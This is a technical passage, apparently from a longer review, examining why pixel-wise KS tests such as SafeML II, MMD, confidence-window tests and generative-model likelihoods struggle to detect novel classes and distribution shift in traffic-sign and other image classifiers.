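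The position of a real traffic sign varies by much more than one pixel from image to image. The Institut für Neuroinformatik warns that a sign is not necessarily in the centre and that the images are not always square. According to Stallkamp and colleagues, the signs also range from 15 to more than 200 pixels wide, and each image has a margin of 10% around the sign, or at least five pixels. A sign 15 pixels wide therefore fills about 60% of its image's width, while one 200 pixels wide fills about 83%. Resizing both images to 30 × 30 pixels leaves the rim of the small sign about six pixels from the edge and the rim of the large one two or three. A car driving towards a single sign produces both images within a few seconds.

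Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found in *Failing Loudly* that even a slight difference in position can make a pixel test detect a shift. They studied MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, while those in the test set were more open and better centred. A KS test on the pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the significance threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference was real but barely visible, and a separate check designed to identify harmful shifts classed it as harmless.

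A convolutional network tolerates some movement because of its shared filters and pooling. If one pooling block covers columns 3 and 4, moving a stroke from column 3 to column 4 leaves the pooled value unchanged, but moving it on to column 5 changes the pooled values of both that block and the next. Even with this limited tolerance, the network may give the same answer for two pictures that are completely different under a pixel test.

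Including strokes in many positions in the training images reduces the false alarms, but it can also hide the novel class. If vertical strokes appear equally often in all five columns, every pixel is black in one training image out of five. If horizontal strokes appear equally often in all five rows, every pixel is also black in one image out of five. The two classes then have identical ECDFs, so the test can't tell them apart.

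### Two pixels that differ only in combination

The same thing can happen with just two pixels. Let 0 be black and 1 be white. Known images are equally likely to be (0, 0) or (1, 1), and novel images are equally likely to be (0, 1) or (1, 0).

| Images | First pixel white | Second pixel white | Pixels match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 50% | 50% | Always |
| Novel | 50% | 50% | Never |

Each pixel is black half the time and white half the time in both classes. The ECDF distances from the previous section are therefore zero, apart from random variation, however many images the monitor collects. Yet looking at the two pixels together is enough to classify every image correctly. This is the image version of Rolke's example, in which two columns were correlated in one dataset and unrelated in the other.

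In a photograph, two neighbouring pixels that match usually belong to the same surface, and two that differ often mark an edge. A convolutional filter measures this relation. A filter with weights of 1 and −1 gives 0 for every known image in the example and 1 or −1 for every novel one. The pixel ECDFs discard this relation, which the network's first layer is designed to detect.

Flattening can also cause the opposite error, letting nonsense pass as familiar. Someone could compose a new picture by taking its first pixel from one randomly chosen training image of a 60 km/h sign, its second pixel from another, and so on through all 900 positions. The result would be a grainy blur in which no one could be sure of the digits. A batch of such pictures would still match the stored ECDFs at every pixel, because each value comes from the same position in a real training image.

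Real novel classes rarely cancel out this exactly. Triangular warning signs and round speed limit signs differ in average brightness at many positions, so a pixel test can detect some novel classes given a large enough batch. But the test can use little more than the average layout of light and dark, which becomes less distinct as the signs vary more in size and position.

### Light and background

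Many pixels can change without affecting what a traffic sign means. Stallkamp and colleagues list changes in illumination, weather, rotation and partial occlusion among the things that alter a sign's appearance. They also note that distant signs look coarse, near ones are often blurred, and the background changes as the car moves. But the differences between classes can be small. Speed-limit signs share one general design, so a 60 and an 80 differ mainly in one digit.

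Averaging KS distances over all the pixels gives an irrelevant change across the whole image more weight than an important change in a few pixels. Suppose a network has never seen a 40 km/h sign, which differs from a 60 km/h sign at just 30 of the 900 pixels. Even if each of those 30 pixels has a KS distance of 1, the average rises by only 0.03. Slightly brighter daylight that produces a distance of 0.2 at every pixel raises the average by 0.2, about six times as much, although the digits are just as easy to read.

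The background has a similar effect. Stallkamp and colleagues recorded their videos in March, October and November, so on a summer drive many signs would probably stand in front of more leaves than in the training images. A short batch makes this worse. At their camera's 25 frames per second, a batch of 15 could fill up in 0.6 seconds with pictures of one sign in front of one hedge, and a pixel on the hedge might have nearly the same value in all 15. The ECDF of those values jumps from 0 to 1 almost at once, while the training ECDF rises gradually, so the two must differ by about 0.5 or more on one side of the jump, well above the 0.35 needed for significance. A familiar sign in front of a familiar kind of hedge can therefore give significant distances over much of the image.

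Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, provide some indirect evidence about monitors that use only the image. One monitor they tested learns to reconstruct images of each known class and flags an image if the reconstruction is poor. It judges images one at a time and uses no ECDFs, but it also depends on pixel values. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong.

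The monitor scored 0.81 when Ferreira and colleagues added heavy snow to the German signs, but 0.01 when they used Belgian signs as the novel classes. Belgium and Germany share many sign designs, so some of those images may not have been very novel. But the score was still only 0.05 when they used CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles instead. They conclude that monitors of this type seem better at detecting changes in the distribution of pixel values. Heavy fog was an exception, with a score of −0.28, which is worse than chance.

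### Where the novel images go

Grouping the images by predicted label prevents a false alarm on a road with many stop signs, because the monitor compares the images predicted to be stop signs only with actual stop signs.

The drawback is that a novel class has no group of its own. Suppose a car passes 300 signs, 20 of them tram warnings that were not in the training data. The network might label six of these as general warnings, five as roadworks, and four as crossroads, and scatter the other five among the remaining classes. The 20 tram warnings would be easy to tell from any known sign if they were grouped together, but this split makes them a minority in every group.

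If two of the 15 images in a group are novel, they can move the ECDF of any pixel by at most 2/15, or about 0.13, even if they look nothing like the others. At least six would have to be novel to produce a KS distance of 0.35 by themselves. The network also tends to assign novel images to the class they resemble most, so the novel images in a group are often the ones that are hardest to tell apart from its regular members.

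Novel images don't always scatter across the predicted classes. A network that wasn't trained on 40 km/h signs may label nearly all of them 60, and if the car enters a zone full of these signs, they could make up most of the "60" group. The group would then contain a large enough share of novel images for the monitor, but the monitor would still have to distinguish them from real 60 signs by a single digit.

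### What speaks for the pixel test

The main argument for SafeML II is that, like the original, it needs no access to the network, so a car maker could use it with a classifier that another company supplies as a sealed product. The same monitor works with a convolutional network, a transformer or a random forest.

The distance map is also easy to read, and it shows where an image has changed, which a single anomaly score cannot. Large distances in the corners suggest a new background, large distances in the middle suggest a problem with the digits, and a change in only one colour might come from the camera. This works best if each pixel has the same meaning in every picture. A fixed camera above a conveyor belt, where each part arrives in the same position, comes close to this, so pixel-wise tests are more reasonable there than on traffic signs cropped from a moving scene.

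Some experiments are mildly encouraging. Farhad and colleagues found a small difference in pixel distances when they added effects such as fog and frost to traffic signs, and thought it could be enough to separate the altered images. Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist, in *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, applied SafeML to objects cut out of street scenes, in 23 classes such as pedestrians, vehicles and barriers. They measured the distance between training and test images for each class and report that it correlated with the network's accuracy on that class. Barriers had unusually large distances and an accuracy of 76%, against an average of 91%.

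Bergler and colleagues attribute this result to the barriers coming in several quite different types. That is plausible, but it means the correlation may only reflect which classes are hard. A monitor needs to detect whether a class has become harder than it used to be. They could not test this, because they split the images at random and so there was no drift between training and test. They also used the true labels to calculate the accuracies. They set no thresholds, and say their version was too slow to run in real time.

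### The researchers' own remedy

Aslansefat and colleagues knew about the alignment problem. In future work, they planned to use values from a middle layer of the network instead of the raw image, so that the pictures would not have to line up pixel by pixel. These features already combine neighbouring pixels, which deals with cases like the two-pixel example, and pooling makes them less sensitive to shifts in position. The later traffic-sign experiments in *Keep your Distance* and in Farhad and colleagues' work use features from the network's last layer.

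Using last-layer features requires the monitor to have access to the network, so *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* describes this variant as model-specific. Farhad and colleagues reply that the network serves only as a feature extractor, which saves them from training a separate one for the monitor. Even with these features, however, a monitor that groups images by predicted label can still split a novel class among the known ones.

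## Why many dimensions and small batches weaken the tests

A small batch limits a feature-distribution test even with better features. The test has to distinguish a real change from chance, which gets harder as it compares more features and as fewer of the new images are novel. Both problems affect SafeML II, which compares 2,700 pixel values using 15 images.

### Testing 2,700 pixels at once

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty. Testing 2,700 pixel values separately therefore produces an average of 135 false positives per batch. The number varies a lot because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. One batch may have a dozen false positives and the next several hundred, so the count of significant pixels is an unreliable way to detect a change.

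The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 2,700 tests, a level of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000185. If the monitor raises an alarm only when at least one pixel has a p-value below this level, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% per batch, however strongly the pixels depend on one another. Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction for that reason. Less strict alternatives usually require assumptions about the dependence.

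A stricter level demands a larger distance. For n independent values from a distribution F, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the chance that their ECDF, Fₙ, strays far from F:

P(max |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| > d) ≤ 2 exp(−2nd²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to the significance level α and solving for d gives the KS distance that is large enough to count:

d = √(ln(2/α) / 2n).

The formula treats the training distribution as known, which is reasonable if the reference set is very large. With 15 images, the required distance is about 0.35 at the 5% level and about 0.62 at the corrected level. Novel images could produce the first distance by themselves only if at least six of the 15 were novel, and the second only if at least ten were.

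The required distance grows slowly with the number of tests because it depends on the logarithm of that number. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 56 times the 2,700 in SafeML II, yet the required distance rises only from 0.62 to 0.72. Collecting 48 images instead of 15 would bring the required distance for 2,700 values back down to 0.35.

The Bonferroni rule also has an advantage over averaging because it depends on the pixel that has changed most. It would easily detect a batch of the unfamiliar 40 km/h signs, whose 30 changed pixels barely affect the average. But a familiar stroke that has moved by one pixel also produces distances of 1, so the rule does not correct for poor alignment.

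A monitor that estimates p-values from 1,000 random resamples, as SafeML II does, cannot measure any p-value between zero and 0.001. It would need at least 54,000 resamples to reach 0.0000185. The 5% limit also applies to each batch separately, so a car that fills a batch every 0.6 seconds can expect a false alarm about every 12 seconds. For systems with many simultaneous monitors, Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control the share of false alarms among all alarms as new data arrive.

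### When few of the new images are novel

Suppose a share π of the new images is novel and the rest still follow the training distribution. Let F be the cumulative distribution of some feature in the training data, and N its distribution among the novel images. The new data then have the distribution

G(x) = (1 − π) F(x) + π N(x),

and subtracting F(x) from both sides gives

G(x) − F(x) = π [N(x) − F(x)].

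N(x) and F(x) both lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed π, the fraction of novel images. If 1% of the images are novel, the true KS distance is at most 0.01. This is true of any feature, including the best one a neural network could learn.

Replacing d with π in the earlier formula gives the number of images the monitor needs for even the largest possible distance to be significant: n = ln(2/α) / 2π².

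| Novel share | Images needed with one feature | Images needed with 2,700 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 8 | 24 |
| 20% | 47 | 145 |
| 10% | 185 | 580 |
| 1% | about 18,400 | about 57,900 |

The number of images needed grows with the square of 1/π, so a novel share ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many images. These figures are underestimates because the calculation assumes a feature that separates novel images perfectly from familiar ones. Even with such a feature, the distance only just reaches the threshold, so the test could still miss the change. By the time the monitor has collected 18,400 images with a 1% novel share, the classifier has already mislabelled about 184 novel images.

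If such a perfect feature existed, a threshold on it would flag the first novel image as soon as it arrived, so no batch would be needed. Batch tests are therefore a poor choice for rare novel classes, though they remain useful for small changes that affect most images, such as a lens slowly clouding over.

### Comparing whole images in one test

Testing every pixel separately also misses differences that appear only when pixels are combined. A multivariate test avoids this by comparing whole images. The best-known one uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on the similarity between pairs of images. A function called a kernel measures the similarity, most often the Gaussian kernel

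k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / γ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between the two lists of pixel values. Identical images have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity close to 0. The width γ sets how quickly the similarity falls, and a common choice, the median heuristic, is the median distance between all pairs of images.

If x and x′ are different training images and y and y′ are different new images, then

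MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

When the two distributions are the same, new images resemble training images as much as they resemble one another, and the result differs from zero only by chance. To judge whether a result is unusually large, a permutation test repeatedly shuffles the images between the two groups and recomputes the result each time. It raises an alarm if the original result is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

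MMD can solve the two-pixel example, in which the pixels always match in known images and never match in novel ones. The median distance is 1, so γ = 1. Two known images are either identical or differ in both pixels, which gives an average similarity of 0.57, and the same is true of two novel images. A known and a novel image always differ in one pixel, which gives an average similarity of 0.37. MMD² is therefore 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37, or about 0.40. With 15 images in each group, chance typically moves the estimate by less than 0.1, so the difference is easy to detect.

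If we add 98 pixels that are black or white at random to both kinds of image, the first two pixels still separate the classes perfectly, but they barely affect the distance between two 100-pixel images. With γ set to the new median distance, MMD² falls from 0.40 to about 0.00015. An estimate from 15 images per group varies by about 0.007 by chance, which is nearly fifty times the new MMD².

### How power falls as dimensions are added

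The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when the distribution has changed. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) explained that kernel tests can lose power in high dimensions if MMD² shrinks towards zero. Many researchers had believed that these tests kept their power, partly because the error in estimating MMD² shrinks at the same rate in any number of dimensions as the sample grows.

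Reddi and colleagues also explained why earlier simulations had disagreed. Suppose two normally distributed clouds of points have centres one unit apart along the first coordinate. When a researcher adds coordinates, the centres can either coincide in the new ones or differ there too. If they differ in every coordinate, each new one adds evidence and the task becomes easier. They call a comparison "fair" if the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart from data, stays constant as the dimension grows. Shifting only the first coordinate meets this condition.

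In that case, with the median heuristic and a large number of dimensions d, they find that

MMD² ≈ δ² / [2.72 σ² (d + 2)],

where δ is the distance between the centres and σ is the spread in each coordinate. For δ = σ = 1, this gives about 0.0036 in 100 dimensions and 0.00014 in 2,700, although the Kullback-Leibler divergence is ½ in both. A kernel that is too narrow makes MMD² shrink exponentially. In simulations, power fell with dimension for every kernel width that Reddi and colleagues tried. They describe the fall as polynomial, meaning that it follows a power of d, such as 1/d.

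Their results come from simple distributions, and they say a complete theory is still missing. Photographs should be somewhat easier to test than their pixel count suggests, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

MMD may not be the cause of the lost power, either. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) studied distributions that differ only in their means. In high dimensions, MMD had as much power as tests designed to compare means. When the coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance, it matched the best power any test can achieve against shifts in an unknown direction. Power is then lost because the test has to allow for a shift in any of the coordinates. If only a few are expected to shift, testing each one with a Bonferroni correction can work better, because the size of shift needed for detection then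 grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of coordinates.

The two-pixel example is harder for MMD than a shift in the mean. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, analysed the energy distance, a close relative of MMD that uses ordinary distances instead of a kernel. They showed that in very high dimensions it detects only differences in the means and total variance. Matching and non-matching pixels have the same means and variances. They also proposed new distances that can detect differences within small groups of coordinates, but these would help here only if both pixels were in the same group.

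Rare novel classes are also hard to detect with MMD. If a share π of the new images is novel, MMD² is π² times what it would be if all of them were novel. At a 10% share, MMD² is only 1% of that value.

### Pixels against classifier outputs

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, reports the classic experiment on these questions. They altered test images from MNIST (digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs) in known ways and recorded how often various statistical tests detected the change. They used a 5% significance level and between 10 and 10,000 new images, and repeated each setting on five random splits of the data.

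There were ten simulated changes:

- random noise at three strengths;
- rotation, movement and zoom, also at three strengths;
- small adversarial changes, designed to fool the classifier;
- removal of some or all images of one class;
- the medium rotation, movement and zoom combined with that removal;
- the same medium changes in a batch that contained only one class.

None of them introduced a novel class, so the results concern covariate shift and changed class proportions.

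Besides raw pixels, Rabanser and colleagues tested shorter descriptions of each image. Some came from general compression methods, such as autoencoders, which are networks that reduce an image to a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Another was the softmax output of an ordinary classifier, ten probabilities per image. Testing a classifier's outputs is called black-box shift detection. Its original justification assumes that the proportions of the classes change but the images within each class do not. Under that assumption, if each true class produces its own distinctive mix of predictions, any change in the proportions must show up in the outputs. The researchers wanted to know whether the method also works when the assumption fails.

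The table shows the share of changes that each of four of the combinations detected. The researchers ran MMD on at most 1,000 images because its computing time grows quickly with the number of images.

| Test | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KS on raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| KS on softmax outputs | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
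| MMD on raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 | – |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.61 | – |

KS on softmax outputs was the best method overall. With 100 images, it scored 0.47, compared with 0.36 for KS on raw pixels. Raw pixels needed 500 images to reach 0.47, while softmax outputs reached it with 50. The number of tests must be part of the reason. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but the classifier has only ten outputs, so with ten images the required KS distance is about 0.77 for pixels and 0.55 for outputs.

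Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy Bonferroni correction. The theory makes this less surprising, because MMD loses power as dimensions are added, while the power lost to the correction grows slowly.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the change. With softmax outputs and 100 images, KS detected the weakest noise in 3% of cases, the removal of a class in 7%, and the strongest rotation, movement and zoom in 70%. Even with 10,000 images, it detected the weakest noise in only 10% of cases. It always detected the single-class batch when given 20 or more images.

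The share of altered images mattered just as much. At 100 images, the detection rate was 64% when the alteration affected every image, 53% when it affected half of them, and 25% when it affected a tenth. The 25% probably overstates how well the tests detect changes to a tenth of the images, because two of the ten changes were large in every setting. One always rotated, moved and zoomed half the images, and the other always left the whole batch in one class. Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection as a better tool when only a tenth of the images in a batch are anomalous.

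They also warn that any short description of an image discards information, so some changes to the image will not change the description. They think this is unlikely to happen by accident. It is easier to imagine with novel classes, since a network may give an unfamiliar 40 km/h sign the same confident output as a 60 km/h sign.

### Kernels that learn what to compare

A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats every pixel as equally important. A deep kernel first passes each image through a neural network, then measures similarity between the resulting features. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) describes a simple version in which the network turns each image into a vector and the test measures the distance between the two groups' average vectors. A permutation test gives the p-value. It shuffles only the group labels, so the network has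 to process each image only once.

The network can also learn the features that best separate the two groups. It must then learn from some of the images, and the test must use only the others. Otherwise the network could memorise chance differences between the groups, and the test could detect a change even where there is none.

This approach has greatly improved multivariate tests on images. In *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit Liu and others' 2020 deep-kernel test with making it possible to detect complex differences between collections of natural images. In *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026), a deep kernel had power close to one on retinal scans at every sample size tested, while Gaussian kernels had little. On images of skin lesions, the deep kernel needed larger samples to reach high power. These experiments tested whether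 a treatment changes the images that follow it, and some used samples of 1,500, so they are only indirect evidence about a monitor with 15 images.

Wang and colleagues go further and drop the kernel. Their method takes a training image X and a new image Y and blends them. If both come from the same distribution, nobody can tell from an equal blend which image contributed what, so the difference Y − X averages zero for any given blend:

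E[Y − X | (X + Y)/2 = z] = 0 for every z.

If the new images are brighter, for example, Y − X will tend to be positive. The full method also uses unequal blends so that it works for a wider range of distributions. A network learns the typical direction of Y − X from one part of the data, and the test checks whether differences in the remaining pairs point the same way. When nothing has changed, the test statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues report competitive results on a range of benchmarks and particularly strong results on images from different sources.

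Small batches limit all methods that learn from the new data. A method that learns from half of a batch of 15 has only seven or eight images to learn from. In the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, a network trained to tell old images from new ones detected 1% of the changes with 10 images, 21% with 100 and 67% with 10,000. A monitor does have plenty of training images for comparison. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends deep-kernel tests to groups of different sizes, and power improved when the test used all the images instead of shrinking the larger group to match the smaller.

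### Watching a window of confidence scores

A monitor can avoid the problem of many dimensions by reducing each image to one number. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) uses the classifier's confidence, which is low when softmax spreads the probability over many classes. The method works on a window of the k most recent images.

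Before deployment, the method chooses ten confidence thresholds from a large set of familiar images. About 90% of familiar images exceed the lowest threshold, and fewer exceed each higher one. For each threshold, it calculates a lower bound on the share of familiar images that should exceed it. In use, it counts how many images in the window exceed each threshold and adds up the shortfalls below the bounds. A statistical test then checks whether the total is too large to be chance. In effect, this compares two ECDFs of a single feature at ten points and detects only lower-than-expected confidence.

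The monitor needs to store only the ten thresholds and bounds. In a simulated comparison with a million reference images, it took less than a thousandth of a second per window, while KS tests on softmax outputs took 95 seconds.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with windows of 10 to 1,000 images. The changes they tested included noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial images and ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 classifier. AUROC here is the chance that the method scores a window of changed images as more anomalous than a window of familiar ones.

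| Method | All changes, 10 images | All changes, 50 | All changes, 1,000 | ImageNet-O, 10 images | ImageNet-O, 50 | ImageNet-O, 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence thresholds | 78% | 95% | 100% | 61% | 99% | 100% |
| KS on softmax outputs | 61% | 87% | 100% | 62% | 98% | 100% |
| KS on penultimate-layer features | 72% | 81% | 86% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| MMD on penultimate-layer features | 75% | 87% | 83% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
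| Average top softmax probability | 56% | 71% | 88% | 62% | 47% | 42% |

The confidence thresholds did best over all changes with windows of 10 and 50. But on novel classes with only ten images, MMD on penultimate-layer features did far better. Those features have many dimensions, so a test can still work in high dimensions if the features separate novel images well enough. Each figure comes from only 15 random splits, so differences of a few points mean little.

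The last row comes from comparing the average top probability in the window with the average for familiar images. On ImageNet-O, this comparison was no better than guessing, even with 1,000 images. In an example that Bar-Shalom and colleagues plot, the ImageNet-O window had about the expected share of images above the lowest threshold but too few above the higher ones. An average can miss this kind of change in the distribution's shape.

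Every image in the ImageNet-O windows was novel (π = 100%), which is the easiest case in the earlier table. If one image in ten were novel, a KS test would need about 185 images even on the best single feature.

### Significant but harmless

Large batches create a different problem because they make almost any change statistically significant. With 10,000 images, a KS distance of 0.014 in one feature is significant at the 5% level, and real photos from two different periods are likely to differ by more than that.

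One example is the difference that Rabanser and colleagues found between the training and test digits of MNIST, which a separate check classed as harmless. They found another in COIL-100, a collection of photographs showing 100 objects from all sides. They trained a classifier on views from 0° to 175° and tested it on views from 180° to 355°. The shift tests correctly detected a difference, and detected none when the researchers shuffled the views, but the classifier was no less accurate on the new views.

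Bar-Shalom and colleagues report a milder case of this. Zooming out to 90% lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.4% to 78.6%, and with windows of 1,000 images, their method perfectly separated the zoomed images from the ordinary ones. Some users would want to know about a 1.8-point loss, while others would find the alarm a nuisance. The p-value cannot settle whether the loss matters, because it measures the strength of the evidence for a change, which can be very strong even when the change is tiny.

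Rabanser and colleagues propose a way to check whether a change in the images is harmful. They train a second network to tell old images from new ones and pick out the images it most confidently calls new. A person labels those, and the engineers measure the original classifier's accuracy on them. If accuracy is poor, the change is probably harmful. In their experiments, this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 images, or 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000. They acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that someone can supply correct labels. It is most realistic where people can review the images later.

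## Why modelling the whole image's probability does not settle it

Pixel-wise tests ignore how pixels vary together, which a model of the joint distribution of all the pixels could capture. Such a model could also give every image a probability density, so a monitor could flag any low-density image without waiting for a batch. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) cite a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop for this idea. When they tested it, it failed badly on some of the easiest cases.

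### Scoring an image by its likelihood

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of its training images. Many can generate new images and calculate, at least approximately, the density p(x), or likelihood, of a given image x. Two kinds of model calculate it directly.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, puts the pixel values in order and predicts each one from those before it. The log-likelihood of an image is the sum of the log-probabilities of its values:

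log p(x) = Σ log p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}).

If such a model has learned that the second pixel almost always matches the first, it gives a very low probability to the non-matching images that a pixel-wise ECDF test cannot detect.

A normalizing flow, such as Glow or RealNVP, uses a reversible function f to turn the image into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, in which every number is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-likelihood is then

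log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Researchers often report likelihoods in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. To detect outliers, an engineer sets a likelihood threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images held back from training, then flags any new image that falls below it.

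### House numbers with a higher likelihood than the training photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number images. The CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while the house numbers averaged only 2.389. Over 3,072 pixel values, that is a difference of about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector that flags low-likelihood images would almost never flag a house number.

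The same thing happened when Glow was trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. The clothing averaged 2.958 bits and handwritten digits 1.833. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, a third kind of generative model, also gave higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar images in both comparisons. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and stopping training earlier wouldn't have either, because the problem was present throughout. But when Glow was trained on house numbers instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

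Flagging images with high likelihoods instead of low ones does not solve the problem. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, repeated the experiment with more image datasets. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers had much higher likelihoods than the training images, but traffic signs and faces tended to have slightly lower ones.

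### Simple images and empty backgrounds

Serrà and colleagues attribute the results to image complexity. They estimated complexity from losslessly compressed file size and found that images that compress well get high likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96.

Serrà and colleagues also averaged blocks of pixels in random noise, which made the images simpler, and the likelihood rose with the size of the blocks. This is not conclusive, because averaging also moves the pixels towards mid-grey, and Nalisnick and colleagues had found that lower contrast raises the likelihood by itself. Two of Serrà and colleagues' other collections give a cleaner comparison, one of random noise and one of images that are each a single random colour. In both, each pixel value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255, so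 the contrast at any one pixel is the same. Under a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10, the noise averaged 8.22 bits per dimension and the single colours 0.25, a gap that must come from how the pixels relate to one another.

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) attribute the high likelihood of some outliers to their backgrounds. In their model trained on clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Maps of each pixel's contribution showed that the background accounted for most of the likelihood. An image of a handwritten digit has a lot of empty background, which is easy to predict, so it gets a high likelihood even though the model was not trained on digits.

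Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside the flows to find out how this happens. A flow such as RealNVP consists of coupling layers. One common type divides the pixels like the squares of a chessboard, leaves the white squares unchanged, and uses them to calculate a shift t and a scale s for each black square. The new value of a black square is

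y = (x + t) · exp(s),

and each s is added to the log-likelihood. A large s therefore raises the likelihood, but only if x + t is close to zero, because otherwise y becomes large and its density under the Gaussian falls. So the likelihood is high when −t is a good prediction of the pixel.

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can predict a pixel well without information about what the picture shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on clothing predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as accurately. They also found that layers can pass information to one another. When each layer had to predict half of the image from the other half, the first layer stored information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second used it to reconstruct the top half of a digit almost perfectly.

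These three explanations fit together. An image with a large plain background has many pixels that match their neighbours, which makes it easy both to compress and to predict. Kirichenko and colleagues add that flows have enough capacity to tell two collections of images apart. Flows trained explicitly to give one collection high likelihoods and the other low ones learned to do so, but ordinary training does not require this distinction.

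### High density is not high probability

Even a perfect model can give its highest density to an image that it would practically never generate. For example, a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, because the log-density at a point x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. But the squared distance of a random sample from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared values that average 1 each, so a typical sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the centre. About 95% of samples lie at distances between 54.0 and 56.8.

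The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁶⁶⁷, times the density at a distance of 55.4. But samples practically never come from near the centre, because that region has so little volume. Halving a ball's radius reduces its volume by a factor of 2³⁰⁷². If the centre represents a plain grey image, that image has the highest density, but the model will generate images that look like noise.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that something similar happens with house numbers. They distinguish the region of highest density from the typical set, which contains the images whose log-likelihood is close to the model's average. In the Gaussian, the typical set is the thin shell about 55.4 from the centre. They note that models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate images that look like house numbers,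 even though they assign such images high likelihoods. Likewise, their clothing model gave its highest density to an all-black image but never produced one.

This explains how an unfamiliar image can have a high likelihood, but not why house numbers do and traffic signs do not. The 2018 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues suggests an answer. For a simplified Glow model, they approximated the difference in average log-likelihood between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs as

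difference ≈ (1 / 2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²),

where σ² is the variance of the model's Gaussian and the α values depend on its weights. The three numbers show how much more the CIFAR-10 pixels vary in each colour. All three are positive, so the house numbers come out ahead whatever the weights are. In effect, they sit closer to the centre of the distribution. The approximation is crude and assumes that both collections have the same average image. It also cannot explain the gap between noise and single colours, which have the same variance at each pixel, so variance is only part of the explanation.

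### The same image in a different encoding

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection that applies even to a perfect model. A density is probability per unit of space, so its value depends on the scale used to measure the data.

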